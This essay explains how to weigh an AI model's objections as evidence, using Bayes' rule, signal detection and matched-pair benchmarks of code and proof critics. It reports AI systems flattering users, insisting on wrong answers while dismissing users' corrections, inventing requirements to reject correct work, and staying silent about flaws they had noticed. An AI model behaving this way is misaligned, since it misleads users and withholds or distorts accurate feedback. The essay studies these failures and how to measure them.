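# Is an AI model's disagreement evidence that the user is wrong?

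## What makes an objection count as evidence

Large language models often tell users that they are wrong, for example that a date is off, a proof has a gap, or a function crashes on an empty list. An *objection* here is any statement by a model that a user's claim, argument or work is wrong or flawed. Some objections respond to a real error, while others come from habits the model got from training or instructions, and it would have objected whatever the user had written. The two kinds can look identical to the user. How far to believe an objection therefore depends largely on how often the model objects when people are wrong and how often it objects when they are right.

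On January 3, 2026, United States forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time that day, Wired asked several chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader (question reprinted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*). ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and denied both the invasion and the capture. It suggested possible causes of the user's supposed confusion, such as "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation" (quoted in Gary Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*). That version of ChatGPT had training data up to September 2024, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026).

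Without the raid, the model would have given the same denial that morning, because the training data and the question would have been the same and it had nothing else to go on without searching the web. The answer therefore told a reader nothing about whether the news was true, and this would have been so even if it had been correct. Two days later the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research center at Columbia University, asked the question again. This time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. An answer that draws on a search varies with the news, so it can be evidence about the news.

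### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new information, makes this exact. It is simplest in odds. The odds of a statement are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a user who sees a 30% chance of being wrong has odds of 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43. When the model objects:

odds of being wrong after the objection = odds before × (hit rate ÷ false alarm rate)

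The *hit rate* is the share of flawed items the model objects to, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of sound items it objects to. The *likelihood ratio* is the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls this the weak likelihood principle. For a model's objections to count as evidence, the model must object more often when the user is wrong (the hit rate) than when the user is right (the false alarm rate). The essay *What is Evidence?* gives the example of a machine that beeps at winning and losing lottery numbers alike, so it doesn't help anyone buying a ticket.

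A language model can behave like that machine. Suppose a *critic* (a model that assesses an answer or a piece of work) objects to 95% of everything it reviews. A team gives it 200 drafts, 60 of which contain a serious flaw. It objects to 57 of the flawed drafts and 133 of the 140 sound ones. Only 57 of its 190 objections are right, which is 30%, the same as the share of flawed drafts overall. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.95 = 1, so an objection should not change an author's belief about whether their draft is flawed, even though the critic's maker could truthfully advertise that it catches 95% of flawed drafts.

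A second hypothetical critic catches only 60% of the flawed drafts and objects to 10% of the sound ones. It makes 36 correct objections and 14 mistaken ones, so 72% of its objections are right. The formula gives the same result, since 0.43 × 6 is about 2.57 and 2.57 ÷ 3.57 is about 0.72. This critic misses 24 flawed drafts, compared with 3 for the first, but its objections are evidence that a draft is flawed.

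Doctors read diagnostic tests the same way, with *sensitivity* as their word for the hit rate and one minus *specificity* for the false alarm rate. The overview *Diagnostic tests performance indices* works through a test whose positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 10.3 and whose negative result multiplies them by 0.3. An attraction of these ratios, as *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* points out, is that they do not depend on how common the disease is. The 72% above does depend on something of the kind. Give the second critic a pile in which only 5% of the drafts have a flaw and its ratio is still 6, but just 24% of its objections are right. (This assumes that the flaws in the new pile are about as easy to spot as those in the old one, which may well be false.)

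Someone who has never tested a model can still calculate the largest share of its objections that could be right, because correct objections cannot outnumber flawed drafts. If 30% of a person's drafts have flaws and the model objects to 80% of all the drafts, at most 30 in every 80 objections, or 37.5%, can be right, however good the model is. This limit depends on the 30% figure, and a long run of objections may also mean that the drafts are worse than their author thinks.

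### Silence has a ratio too

A model that reads a piece of work and raises no objection has also supplied some evidence, and its weight comes from the same two rates:

likelihood ratio of silence = (1 − hit rate) ÷ (1 − false alarm rate)

A ratio below 1 lowers the odds that the work is flawed. When the critic with a 60% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate approves, the ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.90, or 0.44, which lowers an author's estimated chance of a flaw from 30% to 16%. For the critic that objects to 95% of everything, the ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.05 = 1, so its rare approvals are as uninformative as its objections. If the ratio for either objections or approvals is exactly 1, the other is too.

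Away from that point, an objection and silence can differ greatly in strength as evidence. Suppose a critic catches 97% of flawed drafts and objects to 65% of sound ones. Its objection has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the author's estimate of the chance that the draft is flawed from 30% to 39%, which is hardly enough to justify rechecking the draft. Its silence has a ratio of 0.086 and lowers the estimate from 30% to 3.5%. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) reports a similar pattern for GPT-4.1, which missed 1.8% of the bugs in hardware code and rejected 58.8% of the correct modules. Its objections therefore have a ratio of about 1.7 and its silence one of about 0.04. An objection can also be the stronger evidence. If a critic catches 20% of flawed drafts and objects to 1% of sound ones, its objection has a ratio of 20 and raises the estimate from 30% to 90%, while its silence lowers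 it only to 26%.

Readers need to check which error a published rate measures before using it in these formulas, because authors name the two errors differently. Mahmud's "false rejection rate" is a false alarm rate. The same paper uses FAR, which could be mistaken for "false alarm rate", to mean "false acceptance rate", the share of buggy modules that the reviewer passes. That is one minus the hit rate. "False positive" is even more confusing, since it means a needless objection if "flawed" is the positive class and a missed flaw if "sound" is.

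### Discrimination and readiness to object

The last few critics have more in common than their ratios suggest. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, shows what. Suppose that every draft has some amount of apparent wrongness for the model. Flawed drafts have more of it on average, sound drafts less, and the two groups overlap. The model objects whenever the amount passes a threshold. *Critique discrimination* is how well the objections separate flawed work from sound work, and it depends on how far apart the two groups lie. The *criterion* is how readily the model objects, that is, where the threshold sits. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard estimates of the two:

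d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −(z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)) ÷ 2

Here z converts a rate into the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. d′ is the distance between the centers of the two groups in units of their spread, and it is zero when the model cannot distinguish flawed from sound. The criterion c is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the groups. A positive c means the model is slow to object, and a negative c means it is quick to object.

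| Invented critic | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Ratio of an objection | Ratio of silence | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to nearly everything | 95% | 95% | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1.64 |
| Quick to object | 97% | 65% | 1.5 | 0.086 | 1.5 | −1.13 |
| Moderate | 60% | 10% | 6 | 0.44 | 1.5 | 0.51 |
| Slow to object | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.81 | 1.5 | 1.58 |

The quick, moderate and slow critics are about equally good at telling flawed drafts from sound ones. They differ only in their threshold for objecting, which is enough to raise the weight of an objection from 1.5 for the quick critic to 20 for the slow one.

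A single accuracy figure does not show which kind of error a model tends to make. Dong and colleagues compare how well two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, judge whether a request calls for an outside tool. The models' balanced accuracies are 0.65 and 0.64, but gemma-2-9b seldom uses the tool and misses many requests that need it, while Phi-3.5-mini uses it most of the time, often unnecessarily.

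Judging a single objection requires the likelihood ratio, but someone choosing a critic should probably look at d′ first, because the threshold seems easier to change. Dong and colleagues shifted the threshold in several open models without significantly changing how well those models discriminated. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports a similar pattern in refusals of harmful requests, where the standing instructions that developers place before a conversation affected the threshold more than discrimination.

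In a small test, a critic may raise no false alarms, in which case the likelihood ratio divides by zero and z is infinite. The study of system prompts uses a common correction, adding a half to the count and one to the total, so that 0 objections to 20 sound drafts becomes 0.5 in 21, or 2.4%. Both formulas also assume an equal spread in the two groups. The models in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) did not meet this assumption, with slopes between 0.52 and 0.84 on a plot where equal spread would give 1. A d′ calculated from one threshold is therefore an approximation and may change when the threshold moves.

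### The verdict and the reasons

The analysis so far considers only whether the model objected. Most objections also come with reasons, which are a different sort of evidence because the reader can check them. The essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks without giving an argument. A listener who knows only who is speaking reasonably gives the geologist's claim a 90% probability and the delinquent's 10%. Once a speaker gives an argument, the listener can weigh that instead, and the more completely they can weigh it, the less the speaker's standing matters. A model's likelihood ratio is equivalent to the speaker's standing, so it matters most to a reader who cannot follow the model's argument.

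So even the critic that objects to 95% of everything may be useful to someone who checks its objections. Suppose, in the same invented case, that its objection survives the author's check in 70% of flawed drafts and in 5% of sound ones, because authors sometimes talk themselves into seeing a flaw. An objection that survives then has a ratio of 14 and raises the author's estimate of the chance that the draft is flawed from 30% to 86%. An objection that fails the check turns up in 25% of flawed drafts and 90% of sound ones, a ratio of 0.28, which lowers the estimate to 11%. The critic objects either way, but it usually finds a real flaw when there is one, so a failed objection is fairly good evidence that the draft is sound. A failed objection from a critic that names defects more or less at random would show almost nothing.

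Sometimes the reasons a model gives for disagreeing show that the user is right. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a September 2026 exchange in which a content creator known as Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen". ChatGPT answered three. When Husk objected that it was four, ChatGPT spelled the word correctly, with four e's, but still insisted on three. (An OpenAI employee said that the voice mode was running an older model than the company's latest.) The spelling is enough to show that Husk was right, without knowing how often the model is right when it disagrees. The exchange is also a failure of *correction selectivity*, which is accepting correct corrections while resisting incorrect ones.

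In the Maduro case, the quoted explanation gave the user no evidence that their belief was false. Headlines and misinformation might explain why a person believes something false, but only if it is false. A reason about the user's confusion just restates the verdict that the user is wrong. A reason can also be wrong when the verdict is right. Mahmud found reviewers that correctly flagged buggy code but cited a defect that did not exist.

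### Who asked for the criticism

Objections also differ in what prompted them. A model may object unprompted during another task, as when a user asks for a translation and the model points out that a date in the text is impossible. It may also object in answer to a neutral question ("Is this proof correct?") or a request for criticism ("What is wrong with this proof?"). Even for the same model and the same proof, the hit rate and false alarm rate differ across these situations, so a ratio of the two measured in one situation should not be used in a calculation about another.

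Requested criticism is the easiest to misread. The request presupposes that something is wrong, so a compliant model will list problems whether a proof is sound or broken. The existence of the list therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and any evidence is in the specific objections. A neutral question at least leaves room for the model to say yes. An unprompted objection should be stronger evidence still, because a model that is busy translating has little reason to look for faults, and its silence should be weaker evidence for the same reason. But this is only an expectation, and ChatGPT's denial of the capture was worthless as evidence even though it was unprompted, since Wired had asked why the capture happened, not whether it had.

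The request can also come from developers, who can put it in a system message, a block of standing instructions that the user may never see. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) gives two such messages for curbing flattery. The milder one tells the model to consider whether a claim is correct before agreeing with it. The stronger one calls for "useful disagreement over user approval" and tells the model to point out flawed assumptions and missing evidence where relevant. An objection made under the stronger message can look spontaneous to the user even though the developer in effect ordered it.

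### Sycophancy, contrarianism and performative pushback

*Sycophancy* is agreeing with or deferring to the user more than the evidence warrants, but researchers use the word in several senses. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found it applied to yielding to users on facts, praising their abilities, and leaving out criticism. Of the 106 experts they surveyed, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts differed widely over which behaviors count. This disagreement affects comparisons between models. One benchmark in the review ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested, and another ranks it as the least.

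The words "more than the evidence warrants" matter because agreement is often correct, and because a user's opinion is itself some evidence. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) build a measure on the second point. They ask a model for a probability with no opinion in the prompt, then with a third party's opinion, then with the same opinion stated as the user's own. A shift towards the third party's opinion may be ordinary learning from what others think. Any extra shift when the opinion is the user's is much harder to defend. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) similarly counts an answer as sycophantic only if there is a cue from the user, the model moves towards the user's view, and the answer gets worse.

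Asking a model about both sides of a question also helps show whether it is just agreeing with the user. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) told a small model in separate conversations that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats, and it tended to agree with both. It also agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but it rejected the reverse about as often, so that agreement doesn't look like flattery.

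Much of this behavior comes from training on human preferences, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they prefer. If people prefer answers that agree with them, this training rewards agreement. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) cites work at the AI company Anthropic that documented this effect.

*Contrarianism* is the opposite fault, objecting to the user more than the evidence warrants. In the table, a sycophantic critic tends to be near the bottom, where the threshold for objecting is high, and a contrarian one near the top. A sycophantic critic's approval is therefore nearly uninformative, but its rare objections deserve attention, as does a contrarian critic's approval. This holds only if the critic is more likely to object when the user is wrong than when the user is right. If a model objects at random, neither its objections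 nor its approval carry any information, whatever its threshold.

*Performative pushback* is an objection that the model would have made whether or not the argument was sound. The term describes a single objection, while contrarianism is a tendency. Such an objection can still be correct. If a critic that objects to 95% of everything objects to a flawed draft, it is right, but it would have objected to a sound draft too. The *judge*, the person or model that decides after reading the critic, cannot tell this from the verdict, because the verdict doesn't show how the critic would have responded to a different draft. Finding out requires a *matched pair*, which is two versions of one item, one sound and one flawed, shown to the model separately.

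## Testing objections on matched sound and flawed work

A critic should be tested on sound work as well as flawed work, because its objections to flawed work alone don't show how often it objects when nothing is wrong. Mahmud gave models 114 hardware modules with known bugs and a correct version of each. GPT-4.1 objected to slightly more of the buggy versions than Claude Haiku 5.5 did, 112 compared with 110, but it also objected to 67 of the correct versions, while Claude Haiku 5.5 objected to 2.

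The first count gives only the hit rate, which is as high for a critic that objects to everything as for one that finds every flaw. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) makes the same point about its own collection of flawed requests, where a good score could reflect "an indiscriminate tendency to critique otherwise valid requests". Conversely, a model that never objects gets a perfect score on a test with no flawed items.

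### Running the test

The test needs pairs of items, one sound and one flawed, that differ as little as possible apart from the flaw. The critic should get whatever it needs to judge them, such as a specification, and something firmer than opinion should determine which version is sound. Mahmud simulated every module and kept a pair only if the correct version passed its tests and the buggy one failed. Mahmud also removed file names and comments that gave the answer away, dropped tasks whose specification contradicted the correct version, and kept only one pair per design. That left 120 pairs.

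The next step is to show the critic one version at a time, in separate conversations and with identical wording. Seeing both versions would make the task easier than it is in practice, because a person with a draft has no corrected copy to compare it with. The order of the versions can also affect the critic's choice. When Mahmud showed models both modules and then swapped the order, Llama 3.3 70B changed its choice on 20 of 114 pairs, usually in favor of whichever came first.

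A test should record both error rates separately. It also helps to decide beforehand what counts as an objection. Mahmud's reviewers had to answer "correct", "buggy" or "abstain", which leaves little to interpret, but a reply in ordinary prose may hedge and has to be classified. Chen and colleagues classified replies by a majority vote of three model judges. On a sample of 500 replies, two human annotators agreed with the vote 95% of the time about whether a reply was an objection.

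The next step is to audit the answer key. Six of Mahmud's "buggy" modules turned out to be equivalent to the correct versions and had failed only because of simulator quirks. All twelve models in the study had rightly called one of these modules correct. The six pairs accounted for 59 of the 118 misses recorded in the full set, and including them would raise Claude Haiku 5.5's miss rate from 3.5% to 8.3%. They also made most models appear to miss 30–50% of the bugs from one code generator, but all of those misses came from three mislabeled modules.

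The key can also mark a flawed module as correct. In the remaining 114 pairs, all twelve models rejected one module labeled "correct", and its specification does require something the module doesn't do. Items where every critic disagrees with the key are a natural place to start an audit, but checking only those tends to favor the critics. Mahmud instead checked modules that had narrowly failed their tests, a selection that doesn't depend on the models' answers.

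Finally, the results should include *pair accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the critic gets both versions right. Ordinary accuracy overstates the skill of a critic that objects to everything, because such a critic scores 50% on a balanced test. Its pair accuracy is zero. Random guessing gives a pair accuracy of 25%. GPT-4.1 has an accuracy of 69.7% but a pair accuracy of only 40.4%.

Mahmud's counts imply that GPT-4.1 objected to both the sound and the buggy version of the module in 66 of the 114 pairs. In those pairs, its objection to the buggy version was correct but was also performative pushback. Claude Haiku 5.5 objected to both versions in 2 pairs.

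### Twelve reviewers of hardware code

The modules in Mahmud's benchmark are short pieces of Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Of the 114 bugs, 97 are real mistakes by language models that write code, and engineers introduced the other 17 by hand. The reviewers could read the code but not run it.

Eleven of the twelve models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, while Llama 3.3 70B missed 26.3%. False alarm rates varied far more, from 1.8% to 58.8%. Together, the models rejected correct code 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. In the mistaken rejections, they misapplied rules of the language, added timing or reset requirements that were not in the specification, or objected to legal constructs.

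The counts are enough to compute everything from the last section. GPT-4.1's objections have a ratio of 1.7. Its two rates correspond to the points 2.11 and 0.22 on the bell curve, so d′ = 2.11 − 0.22 = 1.89 and c = −(2.11 + 0.22) ÷ 2 = −1.16. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the points are 1.81 and −2.11, so d′ is 3.92 and c is 0.15.

| Reviewer | Bugs caught (of 114) | Correct modules rejected (of 114) | Ratio of an objection | Ratio of silence | d′ | c | Pair accuracy |
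|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 110 | 2 | 55 | 0.036 | 3.9 | 0.15 | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 113 | 6 | 19 | 0.009 | 4.0 | −0.38 | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 110 | 33 | 3.3 | 0.049 | 2.4 | −0.63 | 69.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 112 | 67 | 1.7 | 0.043 | 1.9 | −1.16 | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 47 | 1.8 | 0.45 | 0.9 | −0.21 | 36.0% |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B have almost the same ratio for an objection, even though GPT-4.1 discriminates about twice as well. The difference appears in their approvals. GPT-4.1's approval of a module is nearly as strong as evidence as Claude Haiku 5.5's, while Llama's only about halves the odds of a bug. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro discriminate about equally well, but their ratios for an objection are 55 and 19 because Gemini objects more readily.

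The figure of 55 needs care, because it rests on two false alarms. With one more it would have been 37, and with one fewer 110. For an approximate 95% interval, multiply and divide the ratio by

e^(1.96 × √(1/hits − 1/flawed items + 1/false alarms − 1/sound items))

The factor is 3.95 for Claude Haiku 5.5, so its ratio could be from 14 to 217. For GPT-4.1, with its 67 false alarms, the factor is 1.17 and the interval runs from 1.4 to 2.0. These intervals are rough because the formula ignores the pairing. Small changes to the test also changed Claude Haiku 5.5's ratio considerably. When Mahmud asked for the reason before the verdict, the model caught 112 bugs and rejected 4 correct modules, a ratio of 28. A majority vote over five of its answers caught 109 and rejected 4, a ratio of 27. Anyone who has to act on such a ratio would do better to use the bottom of the interval than the middle.

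The ratio also falls when the work gets harder. Mahmud separately analyzed the 22 pairs that at least half of the reviewers had got wrong. On these pairs, GPT-4.1 objected to 20 of the buggy modules and 20 of the correct ones, a ratio of 1, and GPT-5.4 objected to 19 of each. Claude Haiku 5.5 still had a ratio of 18. The comparison is unfair to the weaker models, since their errors helped to select the pairs. But it suggests that a ratio measured on easy work will overstate how strongly an objection indicates a flaw in hard work, where people are more likely to want a second opinion.

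### Real and planted bugs

Planting a flaw is much easier than finding a real one. A program can instantly produce a matched pair by swapping an operator or flipping a comparison in correct code. Mahmud had both a real bug and a planted one for 42 of the designs, each paired with the same correct version, so the comparison isolates the effect of whether the flaw is real or planted.

Across the twelve models, reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. Mahmud suggests that a planted bug changes a single visible symbol, whereas a real one sits in model-written code that looks right. The false alarm rates barely differed (22% and 21%), as expected when the correct code is the same.

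Planted bugs therefore distort the likelihood ratio of silence much more than that of an objection. The pooled ratio of an objection barely changes, from 4.3 with real bugs to 4.8 with planted ones. But the ratio of silence falls from 0.071 to 0.022, so a test on planted bugs makes a critic's approval look about three times as strong as it is. Anyone who plans to rely on that approval, for example to skip a manual check, should test the critic on real bugs. Planted bugs may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether to take its objections seriously.

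### The order of verdict and reason

Mahmud's standard prompt asked for the verdict before the reason. In 15 replies, a model gave a verdict, worked through the logic, and then reached the opposite conclusion. For instance, Gemma 4 31B called a module correct, then explained that the module computed the wrong logical function and was buggy.

A second prompt asked for the reason first and told the model to trace the circuit step by step before deciding. Accuracy rose by 11 to 16 points for the three models that had been giving short answers, and all 15 contradictions disappeared. Mahmud then tested each change alone on those three models. Moving the reason ahead of the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Adding the tracing instruction but leaving the verdict first tripled the length of the replies and lowered accuracy by 1 point. Both changes together raised accuracy by 13 points,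 so tracing helped only when it came before the decision.

Most of that gain came from fewer false alarms. GPT-4.1's false alarm rate fell from 58.8% to 19.3%, while its miss rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. The ratio of its hit rate to its false alarm rate rose from 1.7 to 4.7, but a good part of this came from a higher threshold for objecting, since d′ only rose from 1.9 to 2.2. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy rose by 12 points, but its d′ barely changed (1.85 to 1.98). Gemma 4 31B had a similar gain in accuracy, but it does seem to have become better at telling the modules apart, with d′ rising from 2.1 to 2.8.

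Asking the same model again did not help. Mahmud drew five answers from each of three models, with some randomness in the sampling, and took the majority verdict. Accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 1.3 points. All five answers agreed on 93–94% of the modules, and GPT-5.4 was unanimously wrong on 28 of the 228. If a model repeats its objection when a user asks again, the repetition is therefore very weak evidence. Asking a different model is a better check. A majority vote of three models from different providers reached 98.2% accuracy for the best trio, but that trio was identified in hindsight. A fairer way of choosing the trio gave 97.4%, the same as the best single model.

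### Right verdict, wrong reason

To find out how often a correct verdict rests on a false reason, Mahmud audited the explanations behind all 1,309 correct objections. He gave two models from different companies the specification, both versions of the module and the output of the failing test, and had them judge whether the explanation named the real defect. A third model settled disagreements, and a human checked every explanation the models had labeled false.

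The explanation named the real defect in 94% of cases. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so every time. GPT-4.1 gave a false reason for 9 of its 112 catches. In one of those, the module had the wrong kind of reset, but both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 rejected it for a piece of valid syntax and didn't mention the reset. Llama 3.3 70B did far worse than the other models. It objected to 84 buggy modules but identified the actual bug in only 47, and it also rejected 47 correct modules.

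The audit relies on model judges, and each judge rated explanations from its own company's models more favorably, by up to 9 points. People checked 50 explanations that the judges had marked as false and confirmed 48 of those verdicts. Another check, of 96 explanations that the judges had accepted, found no invented defects. So the 94% is probably about right, at least for bugs that a test can expose. A later section covers whether training can make a critic's reasons more truthful.

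### Requests with a false premise

On hardware code, the typical error was a needless objection. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, it was a failure to object to a flawed request. The models acted as recommendation assistants and answered requests for films, books, news, sports goods or local businesses. They had some data about the user and the available items. Each flawed request either relied on something that the data contradicted or could not support, or left out something the assistant needed.

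In one pair, the user wants brunch on Sunday at ten and names a restaurant. The data list it as open on Sundays from 7:00 to 14:30. In the clean version, the user asks the assistant to confirm it will be open. In the flawed version, the user says it is closed on Sundays and asks for somewhere else. A good assistant would answer the clean request and object to the flawed one.

Eleven models answered 400 such pairs, giving 4,400 replies on each side. They objected to 2,176 of the flawed requests (49%) and 24 of the clean ones (0.55%). The likelihood ratio of an objection is therefore about 91, far higher than for most of the hardware reviewers. The likelihood ratio of no objection is 0.51, so a recommendation without a complaint only halves the odds that the request was flawed. The model got both versions right in 2,158 of the 4,400 pairs, a pair accuracy of 49%. These figures pool models of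 unequal quality. Nine of them objected to 54–60% of the full set of flawed requests, while two older Llama models objected to about 20%.

Pooling the replies also gives a discrimination score (d′) of about 2.5 and a threshold for objecting (c) of about 1.3. GPT-5.4 on hardware had a d′ of 2.4 and a c of −0.6. Different tasks are hard to compare on this scale, but the two situations seem to differ more in the threshold than in discrimination.

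The request itself is one likely cause. Mahmud asked whether a module conformed to its specification and warned the reviewer not to assume that valid syntax meant correct behavior, so an objection was one possible answer to the question. The user in Chen and colleagues' test wants somewhere to eat, and an objection interrupts that task. Some of the misses also occurred after the model had found the flaw. Seven of the models produced readable reasoning before they answered, and their replies did not mention 27% of the flawed premises that this reasoning identified.

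How often models object also depends on the kind of flaw. On the full benchmark, they objected to 77% of the requests that needed information missing from the data, but to only 10% of those too vague to have a single answer. A vague request looks much like an ordinary one, and a model can always guess what the user meant.

It would be neat if models objected too much whenever someone asked for a review and too little otherwise, but that isn't so. Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026), in *Two Truths and A Lie?*, asked models to review 13 engineering requirements for a robotic arm on the International Space Station, checking each against nine quality criteria such as being necessary, complete and unambiguous. Three of the researchers had agreed on an answer key. Over 100 runs, Claude Opus 4.7 found a median of 33% of the problems and wrongly marked 11% of the sound entries, and the best of the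 Anthropic models found 47%. This was an explicit audit, and misses were still the main error. The models almost always missed problems with whether a requirement was necessary or correct, which call for engineering judgment rather than close reading. (The key also rests on judgment, so some of the misses may be disagreements.)

Part of the contrast with the hardware results may come from the unit of counting. Shefa and colleagues scored each criterion separately, while Mahmud asked for one verdict on a whole module, so a single imagined defect was enough for a rejection. If Claude Opus 4.7's errors on the nine criteria were independent, a requirement with no problems would receive at least one mark 65% of the time (1 − 0.89⁹), and a requirement with one real problem would receive at least one 74% of the time. The likelihood ratio would then be about 1.1 for a whole requirement, compared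 with 3 for a single criterion. Independence is surely too strong an assumption, but the direction of the effect should hold quite generally. A critic's verdict that something is wrong with a document can be nearly worthless as evidence even when its individual complaints are worth something.

### Correct software and richer prompts

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, ran a similar test on ordinary Python. They collected more than 700 programming tasks from three public benchmarks, each with a correct solution and a buggy one, and asked five models whether the code met the requirement. (They use "false negative" for rejecting correct code, which is a false alarm in the terms used here, and "false positive" for a missed bug.)

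Even with the simplest prompt, which asked only for yes or no, the models rejected between 26% and 57% of the correct solutions on the HumanEval benchmark. Some of these rejections may be fair because, as Jin and Chen acknowledge, a requirement can allow behavior that differs from the reference solution, but this is unlikely to account for most of them.

One richer prompt added a request for an explanation, and another added requests for both an explanation and corrected code. GPT-4o's false alarm rate on HumanEval rose from 26% with the simple prompt to 59% with the first addition and 73% with both. Its miss rate, already only 2.4%, fell to zero. The likelihood ratio of its objections dropped from 3.7 to 1.7 and then to 1.4, so adding these requests made an objection weaker evidence that the code was flawed.

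Other models reacted less, or differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5's false alarm rate rose from 26% to 36% between the simplest prompt and the fullest. Asking Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Small for an explanation slightly lowered their false alarm rates, but also asking for a correction raised the rates above their starting levels. All of these models are now old, and the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones.

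This only appears to contradict Mahmud's finding that reasoning reduces false alarms, because Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the verdict first, and the explanation came too late to change it. Mahmud found that reasoning after the verdict was useless, not that it was harmful, so the order alone cannot explain why GPT-4o's false alarms more than doubled. The fullest prompt asked for an explanation and a correction only if the answer was no. This may have suggested that a no was expected, although Jin and Chen did not test that.

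They classified the reasons the models gave for 4,190 mistaken rejections. Nearly half (48%) were claims that the algorithm was wrong, often without an input on which it would fail. Another 14% relied on an invented requirement, 13% were claims of an error at a boundary that the code handled correctly, and 12% were based on a misreading of the specification. Complaints about style or speed were rare. A user can test most of these claims quickly by asking for a specific input that produces the wrong output, or for the sentence in the requirement that the code violates.

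Jin and Chen also automated a check of this kind. When a model rejected some code and proposed a correction, their program ran both versions on a set of tests. If the original passed and the correction did not change its behavior, the program overturned the rejection. Averaged over the five models, false alarms on HumanEval fell from 55% to 16%, and missed bugs rose only slightly. These results somewhat overstate the method's usefulness, since the tests included the benchmark's own, and a developer who already has good tests has less need of a critic. The idea is still useful with weaker tests, because an objection is probably mistaken if the proposed correction leaves the code's behavior unchanged.

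### Sound work that takes an unusual route

A false alarm rate also depends on which sound items are in the test. Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, studied this with models acting as tutors in propositional logic. They took 516 unfinished proofs from a university course and had seven models, acting as students, write a next step for each. They then used a map of every valid deduction to classify each step as the best available, valid but no closer to the conclusion, or wrong. The same models, acting as tutors, had to sort the steps into these three categories.

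The tutors judged the best steps almost perfectly but did much worse on valid, roundabout ones. GPT-4.1 rejected 39% of the roundabout steps and 71% of the wrong ones, so its objection had a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected 13% and 29%, for a ratio of 2.3. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 91% and 94%, for a ratio of 1.03, though on fewer than 50 cases. All seven models' ratios were between 1.0 and 2.3. Each model judged steps it had written itself, so the models can be compared only loosely, but an objection from any of them was weak evidence that a student's unusual route was wrong.

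If Yasir and colleagues had used only the best steps as their sound items, the same tutors would have raised very few false alarms and had much higher ratios. The tutors were given the expert's next step, and Yasir and colleagues conclude that the tutors relied on how closely the student's step resembled it. Adding the full justification for the expert's step made almost no difference.

In *TutorGym* (2025), an earlier test of tutoring, GPT-4o graded students' steps on a set of mathematics tutors. It accepted only 28% of the correct steps and flagged 43% of the wrong ones. If every reply was either an acceptance or a rejection, it objected to 72% of correct steps, and the ratio of its objection rate on wrong steps to its rate on correct steps was 0.6. An objection was therefore weak evidence that the student was right. The model dates from 2024, and the result is little evidence about current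 tutors, but it shows that a critic's objections can point toward the wrong conclusion.

A test built on matched pairs should also include a third version of each item that is sound but unconventional, such as a proof by a longer route, a function that uses an unfamiliar method, or an essay that reaches the right conclusion from a different starting point. The results should list the false alarm rate on these versions separately, because it is the relevant rate for users who know their work is unusual and may be several times the rate on textbook answers.

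## Testing critiques of arguments that have no answer key

A simulator can show that a circuit is broken, but no comparable test can show that utilitarianism is false, that a housing policy is unjust, or that a research plan will waste a year. Researchers therefore can't check a model's objections on such questions against known answers.

Researchers can test a model's critiques without an answer key in two ways. They can ask experts to rate the objection itself, which may be easier than settling the underlying question. They can also deliberately weaken an argument and check whether the model's criticism changes.

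### Rating the critique instead of the conclusion

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual if it has no accessible true answer and no accepted method for finding one, but people can still make progress by weighing arguments. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the theory that the best act is the one that produces the most welfare, and Bob replies that the theory fails when welfare is infinite. Bob's point is hard to dispute, but it would be almost irrelevant if Alice had limited her proposal to finite cases, and people who disagree about utilitarianism can agree on that.

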